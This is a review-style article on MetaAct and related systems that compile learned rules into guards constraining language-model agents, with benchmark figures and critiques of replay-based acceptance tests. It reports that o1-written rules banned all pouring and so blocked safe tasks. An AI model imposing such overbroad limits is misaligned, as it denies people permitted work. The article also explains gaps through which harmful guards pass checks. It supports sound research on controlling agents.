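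### A rule about a thermometer

MetaAct's main test environment is *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a text game designed around elementary-school science experiments. It has ten locations, 25 kinds of action and 30 types of task. One action, "focus on", signals which object the agent intends to work with. In a task printed in *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the agent has to measure the melting point of water. It must focus on the thermometer, then on the water, and finally on a red box if the melting point is above −10 °C or a green box if it is below. *PACE* (2026) explains that focusing on the wrong object ends the episode at once with a score of −100, so the agent can't learn from the mistake within the episode.

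For this task, MetaAct would work roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads failed and successful runs and works out what went wrong, for example that the agent focused on a box before the thermometer.
2. It picks a kind of rule from a menu of six and fills in the blanks. Here it picks an ordering rule, with "focus on the thermometer" as the action that must come before any other "focus on".
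3. A fixed compiler turns the rule into a guard, a small program that reads the history and the proposed action and either allows or blocks it.
4. The program replays the guard on logged runs and counts what it would have blocked. If the rule fails this test, the model can repair it using the counterexamples.
5. An accepted guard checks every command the agent writes. When it blocks one, the agent sees a message with the reason and can try again.

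Besides ordering rules, the menu covers pointless repetition, actions irrelevant to the goal, confusion about which object a name refers to, and leaving the place where the task must be done. The guard runs without a language model. Every rule in the tests compiled, even when Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 of them.

The thermometer rule covers only one mistake, and it would have allowed everything the agent did in the run that *AgentGym-RL* prints. The agent focused on the thermometer, tried twice to focus on the water and got the reply that no known action matched. It then chose the red box because it already knew the melting point of water. A rule against repetition could have stopped the second failed attempt, and another ordering rule could have kept the agent from choosing a box until it had focused on the water.

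### The acceptance test

A guard has to meet three conditions on the logged runs:

- It blocks something in at least 30% of the failed runs.
- It blocks at most 15% of effective actions, meaning those that achieved something.
- It blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful runs.

The 30% condition rejects rules that never apply, and the other two limit false blocks. Suppose the agent focused on a box first in four of ten failed runs, and always began with the thermometer in the successful runs. The thermometer rule then blocks something in 40% of the failed runs and nothing in the successful ones, so it passes all three conditions.

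For the candidate rules that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the median number of failed runs was two, so a rule usually had to block an action in only one failed run to meet the 30% condition.

The two limits on false blocks also have a gap. They count actions rather than runs, so a rule can meet both and still make a task impossible. For example, the rule "never focus on a box" blocks the last step of every successful run. In a run of 30 actions, that is only 3.3% of the actions, well under the 10% limit. The rule also meets the limit on effective actions if each run has at least seven of them. *PACE* reports that the simulator's own solutions range from 6 to 153 actions, so a ban on one indispensable action would stay under 10% in most of them. Counting the successful runs in which a guard blocks an action that raised the score would close this gap.

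### Why the model needs successful runs too

A model that sees only failed runs could easily propose the ban on boxes, because if every failed run ends with "focus on the red box" and a score of −100, the box looks like the cause. The successful runs end with the same command but differ in what the agent did before it. Zhao and colleagues found that rules drawn from failures alone blocked 61.4% of successful runs.

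Removing this contrast but keeping the replay test lowered the average score from 50.8 to 47.6 and raised the share of episodes with a violation from 16.7% to 22.9%. The accepted rules did no measurable harm, so the replay test apparently filtered out the harmful ones, but the remaining rules were less useful.

Without the replay test, the rules covered about twice as much, but 6.9% of the blocking was harmful and the score fell to 48.4. These figures are averages over three repeats of the same 60 episodes, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

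### The same rule as advice and as a guard

Including the rules in the agent's prompt made almost no difference to how often it broke them. In ScienceWorld, agents broke the target rules in 70% of episodes with or without the rules in the prompt, and in 0% with the guard. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they did so in 40% of episodes without the rule in the prompt, 39% with it and 1% with the guard.

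Showing agents the rule they had just broken worked better in WebShop than in ScienceWorld. When a generated guard blocked a command in ScienceWorld, the agent saw the exact rule and had two more attempts, but it complied in only 60 of 171 cases. In WebShop it complied in 52 of 59.

The zero needs careful interpretation because, as in the *SafeTap* experiment, Zhao and colleagues counted violations of the same kind of rule that the guard enforces. They also counted only violations of the rules about "focus on". With all rules included, the guarded agents had 78 violations, all of them disagreements about repeating the command "look around".

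The task score is better evidence, since the game calculates it independently of the guard. The table shows the average ScienceWorld score over 60 episodes for agents built on three language models:

| Language model | No added rule | Rule in the prompt | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 44.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.7 | 40.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 30.9 | 36.7 |

The guard raised the score by about 10 points for DeepSeek, 9 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2 for Qwen. Qwen's lead over the version with the rule in the prompt was larger, but it could also be due to chance. In WebShop the score rose by 8.0 points. Part of the benefit came from the message that accompanies a blocked action. In a separate ScienceWorld test, the message alone added 5.7 points but didn't prevent all violations, while the message and the mask together added 8.6.

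Agents can also get such scores without guards. AutoGen, a framework in which several language-model agents work together, scored 54.6 on 60 ScienceWorld tasks, while an agent with constraints scored 55.3 and used five times as many tokens. A blocked agent has to reason again, which takes more computation than running the guard.

MetaAct can also learn rules while the agent is working. Starting without any rules, its agents committed violations in 13% of 100 consecutive WebShop episodes, compared with 31% for agents that learned nothing and 35% for agents that collected written lessons. The average score rose from 48.4 in the first 20 episodes to 63.8 in the last 20.

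### How well replay predicts harm

To test the replay check, Zhao and colleagues scored candidate rules on one set of logs and measured harmful blocking on another. The best predictor of harmful blocking was the share of effective actions that a rule blocked, with an AUROC of 0.966.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful rule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful rules block 30% and 12% of effective actions, and two harmless ones block 14% and 5%. The harmful rule has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless rule, so the AUROC is 0.75.

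A high AUROC means the ranking is good, but the outcome also depends on where the limit is set. With MetaAct's limit of 15%, the harmful rule that blocks 12% would be accepted. Among the real candidates, harmful blocking was 6.5% for accepted rules and 23.1% for rejected ones. Catastrophic blocking, the most severe category, was 0.2% for accepted rules and 10.0% for rejected ones.

The test did less well on another set of candidates:

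| Acceptance rule | Task types with a rule | Harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 16 of 23 | 18.8% | 0% |
| Without the limit on effective actions | 19 of 23 | 31.6% | 0% |
| Without the limit for successful runs | 16 of 23 | 18.8% | 0% |
| Without the 30% condition | 20 of 23 | 15.0% | 0% |
| No test | 23 of 23 | 26.1% | 8.7% |

The percentages match whole numbers of task types, so 18.8% is probably 3 of 16 and 26.1% is probably 6 of 23. If so, the test removed the catastrophic rules but left a harmful rule in three task types. The limit for successful runs made no difference because there were hardly any successful runs to check. An ordinary ScienceWorld agent in the same study succeeded in 3 of 60 episodes.

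The AUROC also compares one replay with another. A high figure is unsurprising, because a rule that blocks many useful actions in one set of logs will probably block many in a similar set. A high AUROC is good evidence that a rule will behave similarly in new runs of the same kind, but weaker evidence about what happens once the rule changes the agent's behaviour.

Errors in the logs mostly made the test stricter. When Zhao and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the evidence, the test accepted 41.1% of rules, down from 64.3%, and the percentage of accepted rules that were harmful rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%.

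### What old runs leave out

A replay shows that a guard would have blocked an action, but not what the agent would have done instead. Everything recorded after the first block follows from an action the guard would have stopped. The agent might have found a better action, or it might have repeated the same command until it ran out of attempts.

The logs also come from one agent, so they have the same gaps as test runs of a single policy. If that agent rarely gets past the first half of a task, a rule that wrongly blocks an action needed in the second half can pass the test. Adding logs from stronger agents would help, as would repeating the test when the underlying language model changes.

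MetaAct includes a monitor for rules in use, which could catch such errors. The monitor never triggered in the tests, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

Other failures never lead to a usable rule. With an earlier menu of five kinds of rule, seven of ten rejected candidates described an agent that left the place where it had to work, which none of the five could express. Zhao and colleagues added a sixth kind for this, but the number of task types with an accepted rule did not rise. In 71% of rejections, the rule blocked nothing in the failed runs, because the model had described a mistake and then written a rule that did not apply to it. This happened in all five attempts for one task very similar to the example above, measuring the melting point of an unknown substance.

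The rules also varied between attempts. Across three attempts with the same evidence, only 2 of 20 task types got the same kinds of rule every time, and 12 got the same result from the replay test every time. The resulting guards agreed on 86% of individual actions. Users of MetaAct should therefore keep the exact rule that passed the test instead of generating a new one.

### When no rule beats a hand-written one

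Zhao and colleagues also wrote rules by hand for comparison. In one ScienceWorld test, the generated rules scored 54.6 and the hand-written ones 50.8. Over three repeats, the generated rules led by an average of only 0.7 points and were ahead in one of the three.

MetaAct produced rules for 10 of the 30 task types, and on those the agents scored 5.3 points lower than with hand-written rules. On the other 20, agents with no generated rule scored 3.7 points higher than agents with hand-written ones, which accounts for MetaAct's overall lead. None of these differences is statistically reliable, but they don't support the idea that the model writes better rules than people do.

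Giving a task no rules can plausibly help, because each block uses up one of the agent's attempts. In a stress test that combined many rules with overlapping scope, the guards blocked 51% of all actions, up from 35% with each task's own rules. In 37% of episodes, they blocked more than half of the actions. Agents with generated rules also used 26% fewer tokens than agents with hand-written ones.

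The generated guards were more permissive than the hand-written ones. For "focus on" actions, they blocked nothing that the hand-written guards allowed, but they allowed about 19% of what the hand-written guards blocked. Zhao and colleagues count these as missed blocks, which assumes that the hand-written guards were right to block them. Some of those blocks may have been unnecessary.

### AgentSpec and OntoGuard

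Zhao and colleagues compared MetaAct with two other systems that control an agent's actions. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for safety rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour something, one rule checks whether the target is allowed to get wet and stops the robot if it isn't. Other rules can ask the user, have the language model reconsider or carry out a predefined action.

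With rules that people wrote, the robot completed none of the dangerous tasks in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang, Poskitt and Sun then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. They report that 95.56% of the tasks these rules blocked were dangerous (precision), but that the rules blocked only 70.96% of the dangerous tasks (recall) and so missed about 29%.

The two figures are probably the wrong way round. There were 250 dangerous tasks, and 25 of them served as examples in the prompt, which leaves 225 for the test. No whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 70.96%, but 215 out of 225 gives 95.56%. The paper also uses 95.56% elsewhere for the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped. If the rules blocked 88 safe tasks as well, the precision would be

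$$\frac{215}{215 + 88} = 70.96\%$$

On this reading, o1's rules missed only ten dangerous tasks, but 29% of the tasks they blocked were safe. One of the errors Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe fits this pattern. Told vaguely not to pour liquids in unsafe ways, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. AgentSpec lets users review generated rules but has no replay test like MetaAct's. Replaying the rule on a few logged runs of watering plants would have shown that it blocked a safe task.

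The other system is OntoGuard, which Liu, Ren and colleagues published in July 2026 and which also enforces limits on the actions an agent may take. The systems differ greatly in how much text their agents process. The table gives thousands of tokens per episode on MetaAct's four benchmarks, which include the household game ALFWorld and the crafting game TextCraft:

| System | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
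|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34.0 | 63.1 | 5.4 | 28.2 |
| OntoGuard | 66.2 | 81.8 | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| MetaAct | 21.3 | 84.7 | 113.6 | 18.6 |

MetaAct was the cheapest of the three on two benchmarks and the most expensive on the other two. These costs are for the whole agent, not just its rules. On ALFWorld, MetaAct wrote no rules because the agent rarely failed there. A low cost can also mean an agent gave up early.

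### Trying a rule out instead of replaying it

A program can test a rule for a game by playing the game. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a function that decides whether a move is legal. The program plays until the game rejects a move that the function allowed or the code crashes, then sends up to five such errors back to the model. After an average of 14.5 rounds of revision, every move was legal in new test runs of all 145 games.

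This score counts only missed blocks, so a chess function that allowed a single safe opening and rejected every other legal one could also reach 100%. Actual play gives some evidence against serious false blocks. With its function, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%. The method also requires an environment in which illegal moves do no harm.

*REINS* (2026) tests proposed driving rules on simulated continuations of the current situation instead of on old runs. Of roughly 39,000 proposals, it rejected 18.0% at this stage and accepted 79.9%. Most of the accepted ones repeated rules it already had, and only 57 were new. Human reviewers found 54 of the 57 consistent with driving guidelines and three too specific. Those three never applied again.

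Unlike a replay, a prediction can show what happens after a rule changes the car's behaviour. But any error in the model of how the car and the traffic move carries over into the prediction. *REINS* also checks every action by prediction just before the car carries it out, which can catch a rule that is wrong for the current situation but not an error in that model. The collision rate was 5.4% in episodes where a new rule applied and 5.8% in the others, so the new rules had no clear effect on safety.
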